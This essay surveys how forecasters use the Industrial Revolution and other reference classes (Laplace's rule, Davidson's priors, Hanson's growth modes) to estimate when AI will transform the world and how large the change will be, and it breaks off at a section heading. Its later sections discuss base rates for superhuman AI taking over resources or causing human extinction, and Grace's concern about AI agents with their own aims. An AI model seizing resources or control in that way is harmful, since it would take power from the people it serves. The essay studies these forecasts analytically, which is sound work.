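# Historical analogies and reference classes for machines surpassing human cognition

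## The comparison between engines replacing muscle and machines replacing thought

From the late eighteenth century, first in Britain and then elsewhere, engines took over heavy work that people and animals had done with their muscles. Many people who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence use that change as a guide to a second one, in which machines take over thinking. They compare the computer to the steam engine and the office worker to the manual labourer, and infer from the earlier case how much AI will change the world, how quickly, and what will happen to workers. The comparison is about as old as the electronic computer, and both pessimists and optimists have used it.

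### Terms

Mechanisation is the use of machines driven by engines, water or electricity to do work that muscle did before. It began long before steam. Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world* identifies the waterwheel, the oarless sailing ship and the windmill as the first machines to replace human and animal muscle on a large scale. A prime mover is anything that turns a source of energy into motion, such as a labourer, a horse or a diesel engine. Vaclav Smil (2009), in *The Limits of Energy Innovation*, proposed dividing history into eras by the prime mover that prevailed. In the longest era people had only their own muscles; then they added draft animals, and later machines.

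Engineers measure the power of both muscles and engines in watts, but thinking has no agreed unit of this kind. One watt is one joule of energy per second, roughly the power needed to lift an apple one metre every second. A person doing manual labour delivers 70 to 150 watts and a horse 500 to 850, according to a 2018 review of Smil's *Energy and Civilization* on the blog Strata of the World. Engineers devised horsepower, about 746 watts, to compare steam engines with draft horses, as Mark Reutter explains in *The Engines of Progress*. The first people to sell engines could therefore tell a mine owner how many animals one would replace.

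Cognitive labour is thinking done by a person or a machine to accomplish a task, such as pricing an insurance policy, reading a scan or planning a route. Economists call one input a substitute for another if it replaces the other, and a complement if it makes the other more valuable. One machine can be both. A steam shovel is a substitute for men with picks and a complement to its operator, who can move far more earth in an hour with it.

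Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as, roughly, AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. The agricultural revolution mostly predates written records, so in practice the term means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

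Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, at about the cost of human workers. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the transition itself. None of these requires a machine to resemble a human mind or to match people at everything.

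Readers tend to underestimate how high that bar is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blames the popular phrase "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* (Muehlhauser, 2017) charts six long-run measures of human welfare and power. The estimates it uses put world output per head between about 90 and 200 dollars a year (in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for the cost of living) from ancient times to 1800, then at 300 by 1850, 679 by 1900 and 6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have moved by as much as five years over the whole pre-industrial period, and by 2000 it was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Muehlhauser assumes for convenience that the Industrial Revolution caused these changes, but calls that assumption quite plausibly wrong.

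*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) classes electricity and the internal combustion engine as general-purpose technologies, meaning that they are widely used, have many applications and produce effects that spill over into other industries. Neither changed long-run trends on its own the way the Industrial Revolution did. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also complain, with some justification, that nobody has spelled out what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean for a future change.

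Setting the bar this high is useful for keeping a conversation straight. It gives no reason to think that AI will clear it.

### From Wiener to Grace

The mathematician Norbert Wiener was making the comparison while the first electronic computers were still new. In the introduction to *Cybernetics*, written in 1947, Wiener described the first industrial revolution as the devaluation of the human arm by competition from machinery. The reasoning was about wages. A labourer with a pick and shovel has to earn enough to live on, and a steam shovel digs so cheaply that no such wage can compete. The modern revolution, Wiener thought, would do the same to the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled carpenters and mechanics had to some degree survived the first change, and skilled scientists and administrators might survive the second. The average person would be left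 with nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. (The economist Wassily Leontief would later make a similar point with the fate of the working horse.)

In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), Wiener explicitly proposed using the history of the earlier revolution "as something of a model". He expected clerks to be as exposed as factory workers, because a computer could keep accounts as readily as it could run an assembly line. He expected corner garages and small groceries not to automate, because their work was too varied or too small in scale to justify the cost of the machinery. He roughly estimated that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established, or under five if a major war sped up their adoption. He predicted that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke".

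Nothing like that happened in the following twenty years. The failure shows that even a first-rate mathematician could infer little about timing from the history of steam. It does not refute the comparison, since the computers of the 1950s could do very little of what a clerk does.

The best-known modern version of the comparison is in Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age* (2014). Early steam engines captured about one per cent of the energy in the coal they burned. James Watt more than tripled that between 1765 and 1776, and steam then freed production from the limits of human and animal muscle. This was the first machine age. In the second, computers do for "mental power" what the steam engine and its descendants did for muscle power. They argue that mental power matters at least as much to progress as physical power, so increasing it vastly should greatly benefit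 humanity. They leave open whether the effect will be as dramatic as that of Watt's engine.

They were less cheerful about workers. They wrote that there had never been a better time to have special skills, or a worse time to have only ordinary ones. According to the radio station WBUR's (2014) coverage of the book, they also thought that machines in the first age complemented people, while machines now more often substitute for them. This is compatible with Wiener's view of the steam shovel as a pure competitor, because the two descriptions concern different human abilities. Engines substituted for muscle but complemented the judgement that directed them, and computers are now beginning to replace that judgement.

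Katja Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, published in April on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, writes that "AI is the industrialization of cognitive labor." Until recently, useful thinking came almost entirely from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to expand. A society could raise more people, but they would also need more thinking done. It could give people better concepts and tools, but these still had to work through human brains, a bottleneck that AI removes. Grace compares this change to farming as much as to steam. In the comparison, people have been gathering thoughts that grew wild in human minds and are now starting up "thought factories". Grace expects the result to be revolutionary because people use thinking for nearly everything, but grants that the difference may be one of quantity rather than kind.

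Grace asks who controls the new supply of thinking, a question the steam comparison usually leaves out. Each person is born with one brain's worth of thinking. Many people sell a good part of theirs, and the head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much as one person has. Workers still keep some, partly because it is hard to sell all of it, and use it to follow politics, bargain and look after their own interests. Those efforts get harder when the people they are dealing with can use vastly more thinking. On their own, abundant cheap cognitive labour would be "actively great" in Grace's view, and a more unequal distribution of it would be bad but not fatal. Grace worries more that AI also adds new agents with their own aims.

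### The argument in premises

Stripped of its examples, the general argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Machines took over nearly all physical work from human and animal muscle.
2. The price of physical work fell, and people wanted far more of it.
3. Society changed profoundly, and people ended up richer.
4. Thinking is a kind of work too.
5. Therefore machines will take over nearly all thinking, its price will fall, demand for it will grow, society will change profoundly, and people will end up richer.

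Sequoia Capital's *The Cognitive Revolution* (2026) makes the full argument with confidence. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that invests in technology, so it has an interest in readers finding the argument persuasive. The essay shows how the steps connect, but it can't be used as proof that any of them is true. For the first premise, it claims that physical work went from 99 per cent biological to 99.9 per cent mechanical in about two centuries. For the second, it cites William Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient engines had multiplied Britain's coal consumption. It briefly defends the fourth by arguing that although physical work is force times distance and cognitive work is thinking, both are scarce, both have a price, and people apply both to tasks they want done. It then forecasts that machines will soon do 99.9 per cent of cognitive work.

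The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise. People may well buy thinking much as they buy hauling, which would be a reason to expect cheaper thinking to find more buyers, but not a reason to expect machines to be able to think. The physics of heat and pressure that let steam engines haul coal has no bearing on whether a computer can draft a contract. The industrial record can therefore support at most a conditional claim about what will follow if machines come to do most thinking cheaply. Evidence that they will do so has to come from AI itself.

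### Size, suddenness and the fate of workers

The conclusion also combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. They concern how large the change will be, how sudden it will be, and what will happen to people who now live by selling their work.

The most direct argument from the comparison is for a large change. If cheap physical power helped raise output per head more than thirtyfold from its 1800 level, and thinking is as widely useful as muscle, cheap thinking could plausibly have a similar effect. This depends on how much of the earlier rise was due to engines, and on how much cheap thinking can accomplish while other things stay scarce.

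The comparison gives less support for a sudden change, because the Industrial Revolution was slow by the standards of a human life. World output per head had reached only 300 dollars by 1850, more than seventy years after Watt's improvements, and most of the rise came after 1900. Wiener noted that manufacturers first treated the electric motor as just another way to drive existing processes, and that only later did it lead to a new kind of factory. In a footnote to the Open Philanthropy note, Muehlhauser suggests that the eventual effects of the Industrial Revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, long before most people felt them. Even if the change is dated to then, the history of engines replacing muscle doesn't imply a change within a few years. Yet a Sequoia piece says that a farmhand's son had forty years to become a factory hand, and that the cognitive revolution may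 allow five. Konstantine Buhler made the same claim at the firm's AI Ascent 2026 event, saying the cognitive revolution would follow the arc of the industrial one, "just bigger and faster". The claim that it will be faster doesn't follow from the comparison and needs its own evidence, such as data on how quickly firms adopt software.

People draw opposite conclusions about workers from the same history. Wiener predicted mass unemployment, while Brynjolfsson and McAfee predicted gains for some and losses for perhaps a great many. The Sequoia essay expects workers to do very well in aggregate, because farming fell from over three quarters of American workers in 1800 to about one per cent now while new occupations absorbed the rest. It grants that many handloom weavers lost out. The forecast that machines will do 99.9 per cent of all thinking does not settle the disagreement, because it expects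 machines to reach that share by computing so much more, with people thinking no less than before. A human share of 0.1 per cent is therefore compatible with either full employment or very little. The outcome depends on whether people still have something to sell that machines do not supply more cheaply.

### Analogy and reference class

Writers on this subject reason from the past in two ways, which need different support. One is analogy, which applies a conclusion from one past case to a new one because the same mechanism is at work in both. For muscle and thought, the proposed mechanism is that people become able to manufacture something that only living bodies could supply before, in amounts that grew only as fast as the number of bodies. Testing an analogy means checking whether the mechanism really operated in the first case, whether it is present in the second, and whether anything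 in the second case blocks it. Wiener's "model" and Grace's use of industrialization are both analogies.

A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one that their outcomes can be used to predict it. A forecaster sets a rule for which cases belong, then counts how many had a given outcome. That share is the outcome's base rate, and a forecast can start from it even if the forecaster doesn't know why the outcome occurs. A single case provides almost no evidence of a base rate. Sequoia's conclusion that "we have made this trip before" suggests a track record, but there was only one trip, so the prediction depends on whether the mechanism at work when engines replaced muscle also applies when machines replace thought.

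In a 2016 post, Karnofsky counted two epochal transitions, the agricultural and the industrial, in roughly the last 10,000 years, and argued that it would be a mistake to dismiss another as unprecedented or impossible. That is a modest and fair conclusion to draw from two cases. If such transitions happened at a steady rate, there would be one every 5,000 years, or about a 0.4 per cent chance of one in any given twenty years. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. This estimate was higher mainly because of long discussions with AI researchers about recent progress and the remaining technical problems.

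## Choosing a reference class and counting its members

Karnofsky's rate of one epochal transition every 5,000 years depends on his choice of what to count. Someone who counted inventions, or years of AI research, would have started from a different rate. This is the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing about the event settles which one to use. For example, sixty-year-olds, marathon runners and smokers die at different rates, and one person can be all three. Narrowing a class makes its members more relevant but leaves fewer to count, so an insurer who looked only at sixty-year-old marathon runners who smoke would find very few of them.

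Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, compares AI with three precedents and gets a different forecast from each. Nuclear technology suggests a risk of irreversible catastrophe, and AI may be harder to contain, because fission needs rare materials while anyone can cheaply copy a released model. The Industrial Revolution suggests long-run growth, with many workers displaced before most people benefit. Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones suggest that AI is a fourth wave of the same kind, with falling costs, widespread use and a few dominant producers. Makrehchi thinks all three comparisons hold at once, but even if they do, they don't give a forecaster a probability for any of the outcomes.

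Makrehchi also lists seven upheavals: writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. He argues that societies eventually absorbed each of them, so history contains no true singularity. The Columbian Exchange, which carried people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, fits the list poorly because the Aztec and Inca states did not survive it, although European states absorbed it.

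### Inside and outside views

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* explains the difference with an example from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. A team designing a school curriculum can estimate its finishing date from what the curriculum has to contain and who is writing it, or from how long earlier teams took.

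The outside view suits curricula because there have been many of them and people agree on what counts as one. Machines that surpass human thought have no obvious reference class like this. The table lists six candidates.

| Class | Members | Size | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new technologies | Everything on a timeline of inventions | Hundreds | About a 1% chance of transforming the world |
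| General-purpose technologies | Steam engines, electricity, computers | A few undisputed members | Wide effects that arrive slowly |
| Automation of a trade | Handloom weaving, saddle making | Large, but without a standard count | Losses in one trade and gains in related ones |
| Machines overtaking a human faculty | Strength, arithmetic, perhaps chess | A handful, with no agreed list | Machines end up doing nearly all of that work |
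| Accelerations of economic growth | Farming, industry | Two | Growth 60 to 250 times as fast |
| Arrival of a more capable species | Humans, all great apes or all primates | 1, 8 or about 450 | Loss of anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of large animal species |

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) uses Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions to estimate how likely a new invention is to cause a change on the scale of writing or the Industrial Revolution. If every invention on the timeline counts, the chance is about 1 per cent within fifty years. It rises to 18 per cent if only inventions that could have looked world-changing beforehand count. AI belongs in this narrower group, but the person who chose its members already knew how the inventions had turned out.

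Like electricity, computers spread widely without changing the long-run growth trend. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson points out that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had much visible effect on the figures.

Hanson's example of automation in a trade is the mass-produced car, which in the 1920s raised the pay of machinists and designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands. Cases like this could make a good reference class for predicting how automation will affect one occupation, but they are a poor guide to what happens when machines can do most jobs at once.

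The class closest to the question, machines overtaking a human faculty, is also the hardest to count. Strength and arithmetic belong in it, but chess could be a faculty or just a game. Arithmetic followed the same course as strength, but a class with so few members is really a small set of analogies.

The six classes also help answer different questions. Accelerations of growth bear on how large and sudden the change will be, trades on what happens to workers, and species on who ends up in control. None of them indicates when machines will match human thought. Forecasters have counted the years people have spent trying to build such machines to estimate that date.

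### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked what probability someone should give to the sun rising tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. The observed frequency is 100 per cent, but using that as the estimate would be far too confident if N is three. Laplace assumed that the chance of a sunrise is the same every day but unknown, and that before any observations every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if the observer had already seen one sunrise and one failure before starting to count.

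The rule also works for things that have never happened. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). To find the chance of at least one success in the next m years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of success comes to

m / (n + m + 1).

Davidson (2021) applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defining it as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. This gives a 16/81, or about 20 per cent, chance of AGI by 2036. Other starting dates give very different answers.

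| Start of the count | Reason for starting then | Failed years by end of 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain's becomes affordable | 20 | 43% |
| 1956 | AI research begins | 64 | 20% |
| 1800 | Industrial Revolution | 220 | 7% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | About 7,000 | 0.2% |

The evidence about AI is the same in every row. Davidson thought the last row was misleading, because there was much less technical progress in 5000 BC than there is in a year now. Giving ancient years less weight brings the chance back up to 5 to 7 per cent.

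Changing the class affects the estimate as much as changing the date. If we count accelerations of economic growth, and accept Karnofsky's two in about 10,000 years, the rule gives a probability of 3/10,002 a year, or about 0.5 per cent over sixteen years. That is a fortieth of the figure from counting years of AI research, even though it covers accelerations of growth from any cause.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

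Davidson calculated the 20 per cent figure mainly to show what was wrong with it. Laplace's rule gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91 per cent chance within ten years, but ambitious projects rarely succeed in their first year. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. It is 83 per cent if each trial lasts two years and 99 per cent if each lasts a month.

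Davidson's solution was to keep the method but let the forecaster choose four inputs. Two of them are the starting date and what counts as a trial. Another is the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success before any failures have come in. The last is a number of imaginary earlier successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If that number is one and the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance of success in the next m trials after n failures is

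m / (N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. Setting it to 300, Davidson's central choice, gives 16/379, or about 4 per cent by 2036.

The result depends mostly on N, which Davidson chose using four reference classes. He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 that had succeeded, with a median time of 75 years, and derived values from 1/3,000 at the lowest to 1/50 at the most optimistic. The list left out failures, so his cautious estimate of 1/300 includes a correction for them. Technologies that transformed work and society gave a ceiling of 1/130, assuming there had been two. As a check against forecasting too many revolutions at once, he also considered everything that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, which gave a ceiling of 1/100. The fourth class was unsolved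 mathematical conjectures, which the research group AI Impacts had found to have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. This class had the best data, but Davidson considered it the least relevant.

He then repeated the calculation with trials based on the amount of research done, or on the computing power used to train the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8 and 15 per cent. To combine the results, he gave an initial weight of 30 per cent to each of the three versions and 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI can never exist, and said that he had set these weights by intuition. The überall chance of AGI came to 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. Other inputs that he found plausible gave between 1 and 18 per cent by 2036.

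A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Davidson argued that the trials need not be real, since they only spread probability over how much effort AGI might take. He also tried a version in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. After a few decades, its yearly chances of success were within a factor of two of the original version's.

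The report is now mostly of historical interest. If 2021 to 2025 count as five more failures, the central calendar-year estimate falls from 16/379 to 11/379, or from 4.2 to 2.9 per cent. Yet over those five years, AI systems became able to do many cognitive tasks that none could do before. The method leaves this out because it takes account of research inputs and the absence of AGI but ignores evidence about how close AGI is, a weakness Davidson had acknowledged. Davidson's later work is more about mechanisms. An article of September 2026, listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, argues that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle of AI improving AI) but not prevent it.

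### Hanson's growth modes

Davidson's method gives a date but not the size of the change. Hanson (1998, revised 2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, tried to forecast both from two million years of world output. He proposed that the economy grows at a steady exponential rate for a very long time and then switches to a much faster one, and he called each period of steady growth a growth mode.

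Hanson fitted two models to 54 data points. The first adds four exponential curves together. The second, which he preferred, uses three curves and combines each pair, x and y, as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). The exponent a controls how abrupt a transition is. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. Higher values make the transition sharper, and values near zero make it very gradual. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the start of farming and 0.094 for the start of industry. Hanson's explanation was that farming competed with foraging for land and labour and so replaced it, while industry and farming made each other more productive.

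| Growth mode | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Doubling time, preferred model | Doubling time, 2008 essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | About 250,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | About 900 years |
| Intermediate | 58 years | None | None |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | About 15 years |
| Next mode | 0.05 to 4 years | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | A week to a month |

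The preferred model has a shorter doubling time for industry than the observed 15 years or so because the industrial transition is still under way in the model, and the industrial mode becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020.

The forecast for the next mode assumes that the next speed-up will be about as large as earlier ones. In the preferred model, growth became about 250 times as fast with farming and about 140 times as fast with industry. Hanson got a third ratio, about 150, by treating the evolution of animal brains, whose largest size doubled roughly every 34 million years, as the mode before foraging. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. If a mode that fast first became noticeable in 2041 and hit no limits, by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

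The other model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7. But it splits the industrial transition into two smaller steps, the smaller of which speeds growth up less than fourfold, so its range for the next doubling time extends to four years. Choosing between two nearly equal fits therefore changes the forecast doubling time from two weeks to anything up to four years. The essay in IEEE Spectrum has a smaller problem. It forecasts a speed-up of 60 to 250 times from a 15-year doubling time, which works out at three weeks to three months, but it gives the range as a week to a month, which fits a starting doubling time of about six years.

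Hanson was less confident about the date. If each mode lasts for about as many doublings of output as the earlier economic modes did, the preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996. The number of doublings in brain size puts it in 2072. He also tested both models on data up to 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. He concluded that the models were worse at predicting dates than growth rates.

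Two transitions are very few to generalise from. Their ratios could be similar by coincidence, and brain size does not supply a third case because it does not measure economic output. Hanson answered in 2008 that it would be foolish to be confident that every pattern will continue, but also foolish to ignore the ones we can see. He is more cautious in the abstract of a later version of the paper, writing that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

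The early figures are also mostly guesses. Hanson took his output series from the economic historian Bradford De Long, who derived the older values from population estimates, reasoning that income per head stayed near subsistence for most of history. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson had only two population estimates, one for about 2 million BC and one that he dated to 750,000 BC. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked for the source of the population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, they all came from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long's series uses the same estimates.

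Garfinkel mainly disputed a rival theory, in which growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets larger. He found little support for it and thought a one-off jump around the Industrial Revolution was at least as consistent with the evidence. A reviewer of his draft disagreed, arguing that continuous acceleration needs fewer adjustable numbers than three separate exponentials and fits the figures after 1500 much better. The reviewer attributed the belief in separate revolutions largely to folklore about growth. If the reviewer is right, there were no distinct transitions, and Hanson's class has no members.

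### The dispute over picking a class

People have argued for over twenty years about whether exercises like Hanson's deserve the authority of the outside view. In a 2005 mailing-list debate with Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, said that an outside view needs cases that are nearly independent draws from the same process, and that nothing in the past resembles the arrival of AI closely enough. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that useful comparisons don't require such strict conditions, and proposed a class containing every event that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing like it had happened before. Forecasters could then check how many of the predictions came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that if a class isn't immediately obvious, a forecaster can't make one up and call it an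 outside view.

Hanson's proposal is clever because it turns the claim that AI is unique into a rule for membership in the reference class. But he gave no count of the members, so the proposal didn't provide a base rate.

Later Hanson warned readers to expect excuses for why the next singularity would be an exception, just as people had said the old rules did not apply to dotcom companies. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, complained that people invoke the outside view to shut down a debate when the evidence is too weak to justify ending it. He also thought they search selectively for a reference class that supports their view. His example was aimed at Hanson, who expected AIs to trade peacefully with people. Contact between societies has arguably grown more peaceful as technology has advanced, so one could extend the trend and forecast extremely peaceful aliens.

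*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) proposed dropping the term “outside view” and naming the actual method instead. The term originally meant forecasting from the statistics of a class of similar cases, but Kokotajlo had heard people use it for extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only a fifth of uses involved a reference class at all, and he objected that the shared name gave the other methods a reputation that reference classes had earned. Under his proposal, a comparison with few cases or weak similarities would be called an analogy.

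One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that this is no reason to give them up. Another wanted to keep both terms because reasoning from patterns is different from reasoning about mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth modes an outside view had overstated the strength of the reasoning.

Yudkowsky's point about selective search is the hardest to answer, since a forecaster using Laplace's rule can raise an estimate from 0.2 to 43 per cent without learning anything new about AI. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that a base rate is a starting point for discussion. Collecting many classes also shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

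### Pooling the classes

Freitas-Groff did this in a worksheet that accompanies the 2023 document. The worksheet estimates how likely superhuman AI is to cause human extinction and what share of the resources now available to people it will come to control. Depending on how one combines the classes, the estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5 to 60 per cent for the share of resources.

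The widest range in the worksheet, from less than one in ten billion to 50 per cent, is for the share of other species' resources that a newly capable species takes within fifty years. It is not a range for the chance of doom. Freitas-Groff got the 50 per cent by projecting human land use forward until it covered all land, then halving the result to allow for the possibility that AI will change the world no faster than a biological species does.

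Much smaller choices also produce large differences. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans reached them, so the base rate is 50 per cent if humans are the only member of the class. Freitas-Groff then included all eight living species of great ape, on the grounds that the other seven are also intelligent and have apparently driven nothing to extinction, and the average fell to 6 per cent. Including all 450 or so species of primate reduced it to 0.1 per cent. These estimates differ only in the number of species he divides by. Gorillas don't belong in the class if causing the extinctions took general intelligence above some threshold, but they may if any advantage in intelligence over other animals is enough.

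A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested the other human species alive when ours appeared as a closer match. Freitas-Groff had looked into them. Of about 18 species, perhaps one had died out because of ours, and the best paper he found attributed most of the extinctions to climate change. He left this class out because the true rate was so unclear.

No invention has caused human extinction, so any estimated rate for that class depends heavily on the formula. For n threatening inventions, none of which caused extinction, Freitas-Groff used 1/(2n + 2), which gives between 0.6 and 6 per cent depending on which inventions count as threatening. The choice of average also matters. For extinctions caused by capable species over fifty years, the estimates have a weighted arithmetic mean of 6.7 per cent and a weighted geometric mean of 0.5 per cent.

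The worksheet is still useful in the way he claims. Most of its classes do not support a chance of extinction above one half, and anyone who gets a high figure from it has probably put a lot of weight on what humans did to other animals.

### Tests for a usable class

A forecaster should fix the rule for membership before looking at how the cases turned out. A list of inventions that "could have" looked transformative fails this test when someone who knows the outcomes draws it up. Makrehchi's list of seven upheavals has a similar problem because it has no stated rule for membership.

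The class also has to include failures, because a list of only successes would give a success rate of 100 per cent. Davidson's class of ambitious technologies should therefore include goals that serious fields have pursued for decades without reaching, such as commercial fusion power. For accelerations of growth, the failures would be times when an economy began to speed up and then fell back, as historians often say Song dynasty China did about a thousand years ago. Adding such cases would lower the estimated chance that a promising start leads to a new growth mode.

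Finally, whatever caused the outcome in the past cases must be able to operate in the new one. For economic growth, Hanson suggests that a faster mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. He also argues in the 2008 essay that human time and attention are the one permanent shortage in the economy, with about two-thirds of income in rich countries going directly to wages, so machines that could replace them would remove the main limit on growth. That argument doesn't depend on the number of earlier transitions.

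The mechanism is less clear for species. Humans wiped out other animals by hunting them, spreading disease and taking land. Freitas-Groff treats these as examples of a more general pattern, in which a species uses its surroundings without regard for its neighbours. Whether AI would behave like that depends on its goals, which people can partly shape because they build it.

Automation of a trade comes closest to passing all three tests, because there are many cases, they can be defined in advance, and the mechanism is familiar. But a forecaster can use this class only for questions about one trade at a time. The classes relevant to machines taking over thinking in general have two or three members each, so the reliability of a forecast from them depends on the evidence for their mechanism.

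## How far machines replaced muscle, and what that added to output

The argument from muscle to thought starts from the premise that machines took over nearly all physical work, which is broadly true. But people who quantify the change often switch between different quantities without saying so, and the choice can move the date at which machines overtook muscle by a century. Estimating how much the extra power added to output is also harder than it looks.

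### Five measures of one change

A draft animal can sustain about 600 watts, roughly eight times the 75 watts of a person, according to Visualizing Energy's averages. A fit man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand, but only about 65 with a pair of oxen. A 20-kilowatt tractor of the 1920s had the power of about 33 draft animals. *The Contributions of Muscle and Machine Work to Land and Labor Productivity* (Steenwyk, Heun and colleagues, 2022) reports that the strongest tractor tested in 1920 was rated at 43 kilowatts, and that by 2012 the strongest had passed 350.

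However, a tractor does no work while it is idle. A hypothetical farm of that period has one 20-kilowatt tractor and four horses, leaving aside the farmer's own muscles. Each horse works 1,000 hours a year, which is typical for a draft animal, and the tractor runs for 100 hours. The tractor does two of the farm's ten kinds of job, ploughing and threshing. Early tractors turned about 16 per cent of the energy in their fuel into work, while horses turn about 7 per cent of the energy in their feed into work.

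| Measure | What it counts | Tractor's share |
|---|---|---|
| Installed power | What the tractor and horses could deliver at full effort | 89% |
| Energy consumed | Fuel and feed | 27% |
| Useful work | Energy that ends up doing the job | 45% |
| Share of tasks | Kinds of job that the machine does | 20% |
| Output | Crops from farms that use a machine | 100% |

All five figures describe the same farm in the same year. The crossing point for each measure is the date when the machines' total first exceeds the total for muscle. This farm has passed it for installed power and output, but not for energy, useful work or tasks, so whether machines have "taken over" depends on the measure used.

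### American factories

In 1850, human and animal muscle supplied over 80 per cent of the energy that Americans used for pushing, pulling, lifting and similar work, according to a lecture slide titled *Technology*, which gives no source.

The records for factories are better because census takers began asking about engines in the census for 1869. Jerome (1934), in *Measures of Change in Mechanization*, calculated from their returns that American manufacturers had 1.14 horsepower of engine power per worker in 1869 and 4.86 in 1929. At 75 watts a person, 1.14 horsepower is the sustained power of about 11 people, so factory engines must have exceeded factory workers in total power well before 1869.

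That shows little about how much work the engines did. Daugherty, Horton and Davenport (1928), in *Power Capacity and Production in the United States*, added up the horsepower of the country's engines and work animals for nine years between 1849 and 1923. Daugherty, who compiled the totals, warned that they measured capacity, not use, since most of the equipment ran only a small fraction of the time. He also gave separate totals without passenger cars, because people used them mainly for pleasure. His factory figures for 1849 and 1859 are guesses that extend later trends backwards. The introduction to the same volume is less careful. It equates the cheap power available to each American with about 60 servants, without giving the number of hours a day they would work.

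Jerome thought horsepower was a poor guide to mechanisation even where the figures were accurate. Ice factories had 33.47 horsepower per worker in 1929 because refrigeration takes a lot of power. Cotton mills had only 5.28, yet over four-fifths of the cotton workers in his sample tended machines or helped those who did. Some labour-saving equipment, such as a chute that replaces men carrying boxes downstairs, uses no power. Jerome also pointed out that machines could make 75 per cent of an industry's output with 25 per cent of its workers, if everyone else still used slow hand methods.

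Something similar happened in American manufacturing as a whole. In 1904, 62 per cent of factories reported using power. These were the larger ones, and *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022) estimates that plants with engines or waterwheels made about 94 per cent of manufacturing output by value. But people inside the plants still did much of the work by hand. In a government survey of the 1890s, which Atack and colleagues analysed, some of the most modern factories used powered machinery in only 48 per cent of their operations.

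### Farms around the world

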